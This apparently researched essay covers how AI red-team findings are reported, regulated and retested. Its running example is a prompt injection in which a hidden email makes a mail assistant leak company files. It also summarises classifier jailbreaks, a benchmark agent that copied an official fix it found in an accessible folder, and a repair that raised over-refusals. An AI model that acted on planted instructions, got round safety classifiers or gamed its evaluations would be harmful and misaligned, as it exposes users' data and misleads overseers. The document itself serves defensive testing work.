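Even this much agreement is fairly recent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and the research literature. It found that the exercises differed in their purpose (which was often vague), what the testers examined, who did the testing, what resources they had, and what decisions followed, including how testers reported the results and whether anyone mitigated the problems. Without a common form of report, a reader couldn't tell whether a company that disclosed few failures had a safer model or a less thorough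 red team.

Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both that review and the later proposal to treat AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. The proposal's list of duties for host and red team is partly a response to their own earlier complaint, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of that complaint.

Much more guidance has become available since then, so a company that wants a consistent report no longer has to invent the format. Japan's guide specifies the contents of two separate reports, and the OWASP manual has separate phases for reporting and remediation. South Korea's science ministry and internet security agency published a guide to AI security red teaming in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

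Less has changed for outsiders. A guide can make a company's reports more consistent while keeping them all confidential, as Japan's does. Customers comparing two mail assistants still depend on what each supplier chooses to publish, and a voluntary guide can't make a supplier publish anything.

### What European law requires

A law can require an organisation to test its system, report the results, fix the weaknesses and have someone check the fixes. It can also impose some of these duties without the others. A company that must test and report but not repair can comply by filing a report that lists vulnerabilities it has not fixed.

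Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm in the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must assess and mitigate those risks and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

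Article 55 requires the provider to test and to mitigate. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay, but a red team's success in a laboratory doesn't count as a serious incident. The provider has to describe its adversarial testing in technical documentation that the AI Office can request, so the Office may see the results later. Article 55 doesn't require testers to recommend anything, and it doesn't expressly require a particular repair to be retested. All the duties fall on the provider, which can organise the work as it likes.

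Article 55 doesn't cover the company with the mail assistant unless it also develops such a model. It may cover the company's supplier, but a leak of 18 company files falls far short of systemic risk. The mail company may have duties under other laws, such as those on personal data, but it won't get a red-team report through Article 55.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. Its safety and security chapter expands on Article 55. Providers that sign it send the AI Office a report on each covered model, containing their risk assessment results and describing their mitigations. They also commit to using independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and to including any available evaluator reports. They publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside tester's recommendation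 is thus more likely to reach a regulator under the code than an executive under the Japanese guide, but the provider still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, has the most complete division of work. Firms that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers' methods against live systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. DORA isn't specifically about AI, so a bank's mail assistant would be tested only if it were part of one of those functions or offered a way into one.

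DORA's technical standards require the testers' report to include the vulnerabilities they found, a root cause analysis of the successful attacks, and prioritized recommendations. Testers and the firm's defenders also replay the attack together, which lets engineers ask questions that are difficult to ask under Japan's approach, where the red team is dissolved early. The firm then writes a remediation plan that describes, for each finding, the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed measures and their expected completion, the staff responsible, and the risk of not acting.

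The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings, the remediation plan and evidence that it conducted the test properly. The authority then attests that the test followed the rules, but doesn't certify that the firm has repaired anything. Article 24 requires most firms to have procedures for fixing the problems their tests reveal. They must also have internal methods for confirming that they have fully addressed each weakness, though they can do this checking themselves.

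| Source | Test | Report | Remedy | Check the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | Yes, including adversarial testing | Serious incidents; test documentation on request | Mitigate systemic risks | No express duty to retest a repair |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Model report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Reduce systemic risk to a level the provider judges acceptable | The provider reassesses the risk |
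| DORA, for selected financial firms | Yes, on live systems | Findings and remediation plan to the authority | Yes, under a plan with responsible staff | Yes, by the firm's own methods |

DORA suits banks partly because they already have supervisors who know them and can ask about an overdue repair. A software company with 80 employees has no such supervisor, and a full threat-led test would cost more than its mail assistant is worth. The company could still copy the remediation plan, which takes a few hours to write. The requirement to describe the risk of not acting is especially useful because a manager who rejects a recommendation has to put the consequences in writing.

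### An outline for the report

A report that met the fullest of these requirements would have sections by the testers and the owner, and a short one by whoever checks the work. Keeping them in one document prevents the managers' summary from replacing the testers' account. The mail assistant's report could look like this.

The testers write the first five entries:

1. The scope, the attacker they imitated, and the exact model version, permissions and configuration. This entry also lists what they didn't try. Here, they tested email but not shared links, and they left out one high-risk attack because it would have exposed real customer data.
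2. Each finding, with its inputs, logs, number of runs and number of successes. The hidden message got a file out in 18 of 60 runs, and nobody at the company noticed. A separate, restricted annex contains the working message.
3. The vulnerability class and its root cause, with the evidence for each step. Outside text can steer an assistant that can open files and send mail. The change requests show that three managers approved these permissions separately, but the testers haven't confirmed that no joint review took place.
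4. The outcome they recommend, some ways to achieve it, and the finding behind each recommendation. No outside message should be able to make the assistant send a company file or its contents without an employee's approval. The company could remove the assistant's file access while it handles outside mail, or use separate models. The testers also say which attacks each option would leave possible. If nobody reviewed the permissions together, the company should require such a review before the next release.
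5. Any factual objection from the managers, printed beside the passage it concerns.

The owner writes the next four:

6. The business impact, including who would be hurt. The exposed folder contains customer contracts, so some of the harm would fall on people outside the company.
7. A decision on every recommendation, with a reason. The company accepts the limit on file access and the permission review. It rejects separate models for now because of the cost, and states what an attacker could still do as a result.
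8. The measures, each with a deadline and a named person. Sending is off from today, the new permission rule is due in three weeks, and the head of product will start the review process before the next release.
9. The remaining risk, the person who accepted it, and the date on which that acceptance expires. A stranger's message can still put false information in a summary, and the finance director has accepted this for six months.

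The last two entries need an author from outside the group that designed the repair, or at least someone who can publish or escalate a bad result:

10. The result of the check, with the date, the configuration and the new number of successes. The owner books this person before the first test, and the report stays open until the entry is complete.
11. A disclosure record. It lists who has been told, such as the model's supplier, affected customers or a regulator, and what the company will publish and when. The public version can describe the class, the consequences and the repair without the working message.

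For a single finding, all this might fit on four pages. A bounty hunter would normally supply only the second entry, and the owner would need someone else to write the first, third and fourth. A contracted team should be able to write all five of the testers' entries if the owner has agreed to give it the settings and change requests before it starts.

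## How to test whether a remedy works

Whoever checks a repair has to decide which attacks to run and how many times. Suppose the mail company has installed its filter against hidden text. The checker sends the original message another 60 times, and no file gets out. The checker then sends 60 reworded messages with the same aim, and 12 of them get a file out. Someone who saw only the first result would close the finding even though reworded attacks still work.

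The easiest test for a remedy to pass is a replay, which repeats the reported attack unchanged. Variants are harder to stop because they exploit the same cause with different wording or by a different route. A tester who knows about the remedy and changes the attack after every failure is even harder to stop. Testers also have to check that the assistant still does its ordinary work.

### What 60 clean replays show

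If the hidden message still succeeded 30% of the time, the chance of 60 clean runs in a row would be less than one in a billion, so something has clearly stopped it. That could be the filter, but the supplier could also have updated the model in the same week. The checker can find out by switching the filter off and sending the message 60 more times. If about 18 files leave, the filter was what stopped the message. If none do, the company has learned almost nothing about whether its filter works.

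Sixty test runs without a leak don't show that the leak rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a result with no leaks would have only a 5% chance of happening. For 60 runs, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. A much higher rate is hard to reconcile with the result, but 2% or 4% is still plausible. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation, which here is 5%.

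Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. Likewise, a mail checker who watches only for attachments will miss a file that the assistant pastes into the body of a reply, and then 60 clean runs mean very little. The 5% is an upper limit, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists who use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect can make it look more common than it is.

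More runs lower the limit, but slowly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% rate at the same standard takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each run of the mail test takes a minute, the first takes about five hours and the second a little over two days. The company can spend either amount of time on a serious finding, but probably not on every finding in the report.

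These low rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. If each message has a 1% chance of getting a file out, the chance that at least one of 100 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 5% per message, the attacker has a slightly better than even chance after 14 messages.

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one message's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Suppose half of the employees have a setting that always stops the attack, while each message to the other half has a 2% chance of succeeding. The average chance per message is still 1%, but 100 messages to one randomly chosen employee would succeed only about 43% of the time, because the setting protects half of the employees however many messages arrive. The true figure would also be lower if the company blocked a sender after three suspicious messages, and higher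 if the attacker learned from each failure.

### Variants with the same cause

The 12 successes in 60 reworded messages give a leak rate of 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 32%. These results don't support the claim that the filter has cut the leak rate from 30% to 20%.

The 30% is the success rate of one message, while the 20% is an average over many. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it validly. Their example is a medical study comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which more data would not make fair. For the mail assistant, the checker should send the same 60 variants with the filter switched off. If 40 succeed without the filter and 12 with it, the filter stops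 most of them. If only 13 succeed without it, the filter does almost nothing against rewording.

Successes must also be counted the same way before and after the repair. If each message has a 20% chance of success, about 67% of sets of five include at least one success. A company that counted single attempts before the repair and sets of five afterwards could therefore report a useful repair as a failure.

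Even in a fair comparison, 60 runs before the repair and 60 after it are too few to detect a moderate improvement, because a gap of ten percentage points would turn up by chance more than one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the failure rate from 30% to 20%, the company would need about 290 runs on each side. Rarer failures require many more runs. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,670 on each side.

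An average success rate of 20% can also describe different situations. Each wording might work one time in five, or a fifth of the wordings might work every time and the rest never. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed a great deal. An engineer would want to know which situation applies, because a few wordings that always work may point to a specific gap in the filter.

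How the checker divides the 60 runs among wordings therefore matters. Suppose the company replaces the filter with a permission rule, and the checker tries six wordings ten times each and sees no leaks. Runs of the same wording tend to succeed or fail together, so these 60 runs provide less information than 60 different wordings would. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per wording and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 60 runs are then equivalent to about 32 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 5% to about 9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it is good enough for planning. Trying many wordings once each and then repeating the ones that succeed is usually better.

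### A tester who adapts

A fixed set of variants measures how a defence handles existing attacks. The engineers may have used the same attacks while building the defence, so a good result may mean only that they fixed those cases. A tester who adapts sees what the defence stops and tries something else. The fixed set gives an average over its attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. A defence could stop 99% of the set and still have a gap that a patient tester finds within hours.

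The adaptive tester should know how the defence works. A real attacker may learn this over time, and if the tester doesn't know it, the test mostly measures how well the company keeps a secret. The tester also needs enough time to keep trying after attacks fail. If an attack succeeds and the engineers change the defence, the tester should start again, because attacks that failed against the old version may work against the new one.

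The results of such a test are easy to overstate. If a tester sends 100 messages and bases each on the response to the last, the messages aren't independent trials, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial requires a fresh start by someone else who doesn't know what the first tester learned. It would be accurate to report that two testers who knew the permission rule each spent four days on it and that neither got a file out.

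How much a failed campaign should reassure the company depends on how well the testers can tell weak defences from strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a campaign succeeds against a risky system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, which is strong evidence from a single trial. If the campaign would also succeed against the acceptable system 85% of the time, a failure is only one and a half times as likely, and the company learns little from it. The success rate against risky systems is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge how reassuring a failure is.

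Kaur recommends measuring the testers' success on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability being tested. The mail company could adapt this by giving the testers two copies of the assistant, one with the real permission rule and one with a deliberate flaw in the rule, without saying which is which. If they miss the flaw, their failure to break the real rule is only weak evidence that it works. This adds several days of work, so it makes sense mainly when the company intends to show the result to customers or a regulator.

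### Whether legitimate use still works

A remedy that blocks attacks may also block customers. The checker should run a set of ordinary tasks, preferably drawn from real mail, before and after the repair. The set should include harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as a customer's email saying "please ignore my previous instructions and ship to the old address" or a security firm's newsletter about prompt injection.

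The rule of three applies here too. If the filter blocks none of 200 genuine messages in a test, it could still block up to about 1.5% of all genuine messages. At that rate, a company that receives 2,000 genuine outside messages a day would have about 30 of them blocked daily.

Repairs often fail on one side or the other. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LiLCVE, a collection of real vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. Five researchers reviewed the initial 2,888 vulnerability records by hand. In 41 cases, an attacker could exploit the flaw only through a language model, for example by getting it to write a malicious database query that the software then ran. Another 75 flaws affected related software but could be exploited without a model.

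In one evaluation of automated repair tools, researchers built security tests for each vulnerability from the original exploit and variants of it. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the officially repaired one. They also collected functionality tests that both versions passed. A repair counted as successful only if it passed every security and functionality test. The repairs came from five tools, each paired with four language models where possible, for a total of 20 configurations.

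On average, the configurations repaired 25.8% of the 41 vulnerabilities that need a language model, compared with about 37% of the other 75. In seven cases, the model chose tools or filled in their inputs, much as the mail assistant does. No configuration repaired more than two of those seven.

Ma and colleagues report that on average 72.3% of the generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functionality tests. Their counts match this figure only if successful patches are excluded. Of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch, 339 passed only one of the two kinds of test. If successful patches are included, the share is about half. Of the 339, 219 preserved normal use but left some form of the attack working, and 120 stopped the attacks but broke legitimate functionality.

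One of their examples closely resembles the mail filter. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, a model could write a database command that created files on the server. A repair tool blocked dangerous keywords, including "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries that used the word as a name. The developers had instead used a built-in database control that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded. In another case, a repair cleaned up a model's output on the usual path to the screen and stopped three variants of the attack, but a fourth took a path that skipped the cleaning.

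The tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model, so they show whether the surrounding software can handle a fooled model's output, but not how easy the model is to fool. Automated tools made the repairs, and human engineers may make different mistakes.

Ordinary software shows a similar gap. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had AI agents repair 112 past bugs from 84 projects. They checked each repair against the known exploit, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers had added with their own fix. Repairs by the newest of the three models tested stopped the known exploit in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' added tests in only 60.7%.

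In the main example, PHP, a programming language, crashed when a program asked for a range between certain mismatched values. A repair that returned an error for every suspicious mixture would stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but it would also reject mixtures that PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' tests catch this. A repair can also fail those tests because it handles a nearby case differently from the official fix, so the gap of almost 30 points doesn't mean that all these repairs were insecure.

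### Tests that the repairer hasn't seen

Engineers need the original attack to understand the problem, but seeing it can also make their repair narrower. Le and colleagues tested an AI agent on 62 of their bugs, all in the programming language Go, with and without a readable program that triggered the bug. With the program, the agent stopped the known exploit in 95.2% of cases, compared with 69.4% without it. The share of repairs that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. In 25 C and C++ cases, where the exploit was usually an opaque data file, providing it changed neither figure. These are single runs with one model, but the difference in Go is large.

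The mail company should therefore give its engineers the finding and a few variants, and keep other variants for the retest. It has to store the retest variants where the engineers' AI coding tools can't read them. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, the agent had access to a folder that also held the official repair. It read the folder and produced an identical patch. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the agent had done excellent work.

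Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to use hidden tests to study human developers. They call a repair a "fake fix" if it passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test, including hidden tests that try other ways to exploit the same flaw. They hypothesize that developers who use a language model will work faster but produce more fake fixes. The main experiment is designed for 60 freelance developers, but so far only a pilot with eight PhD students has results.

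In the pilot, each condition produced 16 submissions. Developers working by hand made two fake fixes, and those using a language model made none. This runs against the hypothesis, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the 16 language-model submissions were independent, a true fake-fix rate of up to about 17% would still be plausible, and the uncertainty is greater because they came from only eight people. Participants reported that changing a single line could sometimes make the visible tests pass, which is a good reason to include hidden tests.

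### Turning findings into regression tests

Even after a clean retest, the leak may come back if the supplier changes the model or a colleague rewrites the assistant's instructions to make its replies friendlier. Regression tests can show whether it has.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes how to build these tests for products such as clinical research software. Testers first explore freely for attacks that work, then turn some of them into reproducible cases and add them to a fixed suite. The suite runs automatically whenever the company changes the model, the instructions, the way the system retrieves documents, or a large part of the documents. It checks whether the new version breaks a stated limit, so answers can be worded differently and still pass.

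For the mail assistant, each test case would store the message, the permissions on the test account and the condition for failure. Zhou suggests planting invented personal details in test data and searching the output for them. The mail company could plant a file containing a made-up customer number, then search for that number in everything the assistant sends, including the bodies of replies. Before adding a case to the suite, the company should run it against the unrepaired assistant, because a case that the unrepaired assistant passes can't detect the leak if it returns.

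The company should test the model and the software around it separately. To test the permission rule, an engineer can send the forbidden request straight to the mail tool, as OWASP advises. The rule is ordinary software and should refuse the request every time, so one run of each case is usually enough. Tests that involve the model need to be repeated. If an update brings the leak back in 30% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 3% of the time, but if it comes back in 5% of runs, ten will miss it about 60% of the time. The company could do ten runs after every small change and 300 after a change of model.

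Tests of legitimate use should allow some failures. An assistant that completes 95% of ordinary tasks will complete all 20 tasks in a set only about 36% of the time. If passing the suite requires a perfect score, it will fail nearly two times in three when nothing is wrong, and engineers will soon ignore it. But a single leak of the planted file is enough to justify stopping a release.

Fixed suites also become less useful as attacks and models change, because passing an old suite is weaker evidence that the assistant can resist current attacks. Zhou recommends adding newly discovered attacks periodically. A fresh adaptive test is also sensible, perhaps once a year or whenever the assistant gets a new tool. Zhou also wants companies to decide in advance which results block a release, require further review or start an incident response. Otherwise, a failed test can be reported without anyone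 having to act on it.

### Checking a change of policy

A company can test a rule that requires a permission review, even though nobody can replay an attack against it. The company has to state whether it is claiming that the rule exists, that people follow it, or that following it prevents failures. Either of the first two claims can be true without the one after it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What may still be wrong |
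|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | An approved text with a start date and a named person responsible | Staff may not know about it, or may ignore it |
| Staff follow the rule | Releases picked from the software's own log, each with a review completed before release | Reviewers may approve everything |
| The rule reduces failures | Fewer dangerous permission combinations in released products than before the rule, or than in teams without it | Something else may have changed at the same time |

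A document is enough to establish the first claim, and many companies probably stop there. The second requires records. The checker should take a list of permission changes from the software and look for the review that belongs to each, because a folder of completed review forms won't show which changes were never reviewed. The checker should also compare dates, since a form completed two days after the release doesn't count as a review.

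Small samples prove little here, as with attacks. If a checker picks ten releases at random and finds a proper review for all ten, staff could still be skipping the review about a quarter of the time. A company with 40 releases a year may as well check all 40. It should look especially closely at urgent releases, because that is when people are most tempted to skip the review.

The third claim is much harder to support. Leaks are too rare for a count to be reliable, and the count also depends on how hard the company looks. If the company improves its monitoring when it introduces the review, recorded leaks may rise even if actual leaks fall. A better measure is how often newly released products give outside text a path to a tool that sends data out. The company can check every release from before and after the rule for such a path, using the same criteria.

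Suppose that person finds such a path in 6 of the 40 releases before the rule and in 2 of the 40 after it. That looks like a large improvement, but numbers this small could easily differ that much by chance. The company might also have tightened its default permissions, in which case the review may have contributed nothing. To separate the review's effect from that of other changes, the company could start the review in half of the product teams in January and in the other half in July, then compare the two groups during the first six months. With only eight or ten teams, the result would still be uncertain, and a company that has just had a leak may not want to delay the review in half of its teams.

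Planting dangerous requests among the real ones is a quicker test. If reviewers stop nine out of ten over the year, the review is at least capable of preventing the failure. If they stop only three, the review can be changed without waiting for leak statistics. But planted requests only test what reaches the reviewer. A team that finds the review slow may split one release into three small ones that each look harmless, so the checker should also examine the combined permissions of products already in use.

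## Whether single repairs or design changes last longer

A clean retest shows that a fix worked on the day of the test. The mail company also wants to know whether the leak will be back in a year. It can reasonably work through its findings one at a time if each small repair lowers the remaining risk. But if attackers keep returning with new versions of the same attack, the company would do better to spend the money on changing the design. Conventional software has the longest records on this question.

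### Patched flaws that came back

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the supplier knows about them. Stone (2022) counted 18 in 2022 up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that suppliers had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days from the year before. Over the whole of 2022, 17 of 41 zero-days were variants, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

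The patches failed for fairly ordinary reasons. For one flaw in Windows and another in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, engineers blocked only the route that the sample exploit took, so attackers reached the underlying error by another route. A patch for Apple's iOS checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In WebKit, Apple's browser engine, engineers fixed a flaw in 2013, a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were using the flaw in 2022.

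Stone started with exploited flaws and looked back for earlier patches, so these figures leave out the patches that held and don't show that half of all patches fail. If suppliers had repaired 2,000 comparable flaws over those years and nine had come back, fewer than one repair in 200 would have failed. The yearly total is also a poor measure of safety. It fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, but The Record quotes Stone's warning that the drop wasn't as clear a win as it might seem.

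The figures suggest that narrow patches save attackers a lot of work. Stone wants every discovery to force attackers to find a new flaw and develop a new method, but a variant lets them skip most of that. Stone proposes more thorough patches, which don't necessarily require a new architecture. Under this proposal, engineers would trace the root cause, look for similar flaws elsewhere, and show the planned fix early to the person who reported the original flaw, who can check whether the fix is complete. Any owner could adopt this early review, and it might take an hour or two of the tester's time.

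### Android's change of programming language

Google took a different approach to Android's memory-safety flaws, which are errors that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. These errors are easy to make in C and C++, so Google began writing new Android code in Rust, a language that prevents most of them, while continuing to maintain the older code.

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time, down from more than 70% in the first years of data, which began in 2019. A share can fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the density of flaws is more informative. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines for C and C++.

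The difference is too large to be luck, even though Google found only one flaw in the Rust code. If Rust's true rate were one flaw per million lines, a thousandth of the old rate, Google would have had only about a 4% chance of finding so few. A fairer objection to the comparison is that people have had much less time to find flaws in the newer code.

The change also seems to have made development easier. Developers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code than C++ code, and had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This is unusual for a security measure. The Air Force, by contrast, had to get security clearances for extra staff and buy extra computers.

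Google still needed ordinary repairs and other defences. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the checking. The one potential flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Android's memory allocator would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, and engineers patched it before any public release.

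### What carries over to language models

Single repairs probably work less well against prompt injection than they did in Stone's cases. The engineers who patched Windows and iOS could have corrected the underlying error if they had found it, but the mail company's engineers can't do that.

Android's record may make design changes look too promising for a similar reason. Rust works because a compiler can check precise rules about memory, so programmers make fewer memory errors. The mail assistant's closest equivalent, a permission rule, doesn't make successful injections rarer.

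Other differences favour point repairs. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, described a flaw in phones with Mali graphics chips. The upstream supplier had fixed it, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others hadn't yet received the fix, so their owners were still exposed. A company that hosts a language model, by contrast, can install a repair once and protect every user that day.

A repair to a model can also generalize in a way that a repair to ordinary code can't. If developers train a model on 4,000 successful attacks, it may learn to resist others that nobody has reported, though this needs to be tested by experiment.

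### Repairing a small model with its own failures

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ARES* on an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. An attacking model wrote harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and it gradually favoured the components that had worked. In the first round, 63.5% of its attempts found a weakness. The researchers then retrained both the model that answers users and its reward model, which scores answers during training and had sometimes given harmful ones high marks. In a second round, 4.3% of attempts found a weakness.

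The second round was a new search, so its result is better evidence than a replay of old attacks would be. But Liang and colleagues report no new kinds of attack in it. They acknowledge that their coverage depends on the list of components, which is limited to single text messages. They also acknowledge that they didn't design the method to stop certain specialised jailbreaks or to handle models that use tools. The 4.3% therefore shows that the repair held against new attacks of a familiar kind, but it is weak evidence about how a mail assistant would handle hidden instructions in the emails it reads.

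The discovery rate also appears to include cases in which only the reward model failed, so an attacker's success rate could be lower. Still, 4.3% is 43 weaknesses per thousand attempts, and an automated attacker can easily make that many attempts.

Results on public test sets suggest that the repair also helped against attacks that weren't used to make it. The share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests. The repair used 4,000 examples from the red team. Training instead on 10,800 examples from a general safety dataset raised the HarmBench figure only to 88%, so for this model, examples aimed at its particular weaknesses helped more than a larger number of general ones.

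The repair made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 7% to 10%. The training data deliberately included harmless requests that look harmful. Without these examples, wrong refusals rose to 19%, while the StrongReject score improved by only two more points. An owner who tested only for attacks would have chosen the version without them, even though it wrongly refused nearly twice as many harmless requests.

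In another of the paper's comparisons, the researchers retrained only the model that answers users, on 3,000 successful attacks, and it gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench requests. When they repaired the reward model first, 2,000 samples were enough to reach 91%. The reward model had been supplying a faulty training signal, and correcting this one cause of the failures seems to have helped more than adding another thousand examples. However, the researchers tested both versions on fixed test sets and did not adapt attacks to either.

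### What two companies did with government reports

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and of the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. Many of the findings were universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across most harmful requests in a domain.

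| Company | What testers showed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two software flaws that, combined with hijacking the agent, let an attacker take over a session about half the time | Repaired them within one business day |
| OpenAI | Product settings that let harmful content in or out without moderation | Changed the settings |
| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks that got past its monitors | Improved the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
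| Anthropic | False annotations that made classifiers let content through | Patched the weaknesses |
| Anthropic | Disguised requests that classifiers didn't recognise | Improved detection |
| Anthropic | A universal jailbreak that encoded whole exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to address the vulnerability class |

The quickest repair dealt with conventional software flaws, which have a definite location in the code. OpenAI doesn't say which part of the attack it fixed, but closing either flaw might have been enough to stop it, even though nobody has a complete fix for hijacking. Anthropic's redesign followed an attack that its standard methods couldn't detect. A patch for that one encoding would not have stopped similar attacks that used other encodings.

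Anthropic describes only one redesign, and OpenAI doesn't call any of its changes a redesign. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and further training for classifiers. Some of the engineering fixes may have been larger than the term suggests. But even with expert testers and companies willing to make changes, most reports seem to have led to repairs of existing parts.

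Both companies gave the testers far more access than a bounty hunter gets. They could use unreleased versions of the safeguards, and models without the usual protections. Anthropic shared documents on its safeguard architecture and the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' reasoning and switch off some defences to test others separately. Tests like these can show which layer failed and why, which an owner needs to know before redesigning anything. They also reveal weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would struggle to find, as OpenAI points out, so the findings may overstate the immediate danger.

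Time with the system also mattered. CAISI at first thought the two ChatGPT Agent flaws were useless to an attacker, and only later found a way to combine them with hijacking. If it had stopped after the first analysis, it would have had two findings without demonstrable impact, and some bounty programmes reject those. Because both companies gave deep access, the accounts can't show how many redesigns would have followed without it.

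The companies are reporting on themselves and chose which findings to describe. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the UK testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for information on the improvements. Neither government statement includes results that would let an outsider check whether a particular fix held.

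### What later rounds found

The most detailed follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Anthropic. It compares the previous generation of classifiers with three newer systems. In the older system, separate classifiers read the user's prompt and the model's answer. Testers got past it by scattering harmful material through a longer text, or by getting answers that looked harmless without the question. The newer systems read the answer together with the prompt.

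Outside testers, working for rewards, tried to find universal jailbreaks for each system. The researchers called a flaw high-risk if testers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Protected model | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
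| Reads prompt and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| The same, in two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The production version's flaw rate is about a quarter of the old system's, but it is based on a single flaw. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, and a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they aren't when one person makes thousands of them.

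The redesign doesn't seem to have made the product less useful. The production version refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation, and needed far less computing power. But the protection wasn't permanent. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

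This is the closest published comparison to one that could settle the dispute, but the protected models, the rewards and the amount of testing all varied. No version kept the old design and received a patch for each attack. The paper also doesn't say whether its design change is the restructuring that Anthropic described in September 2025.

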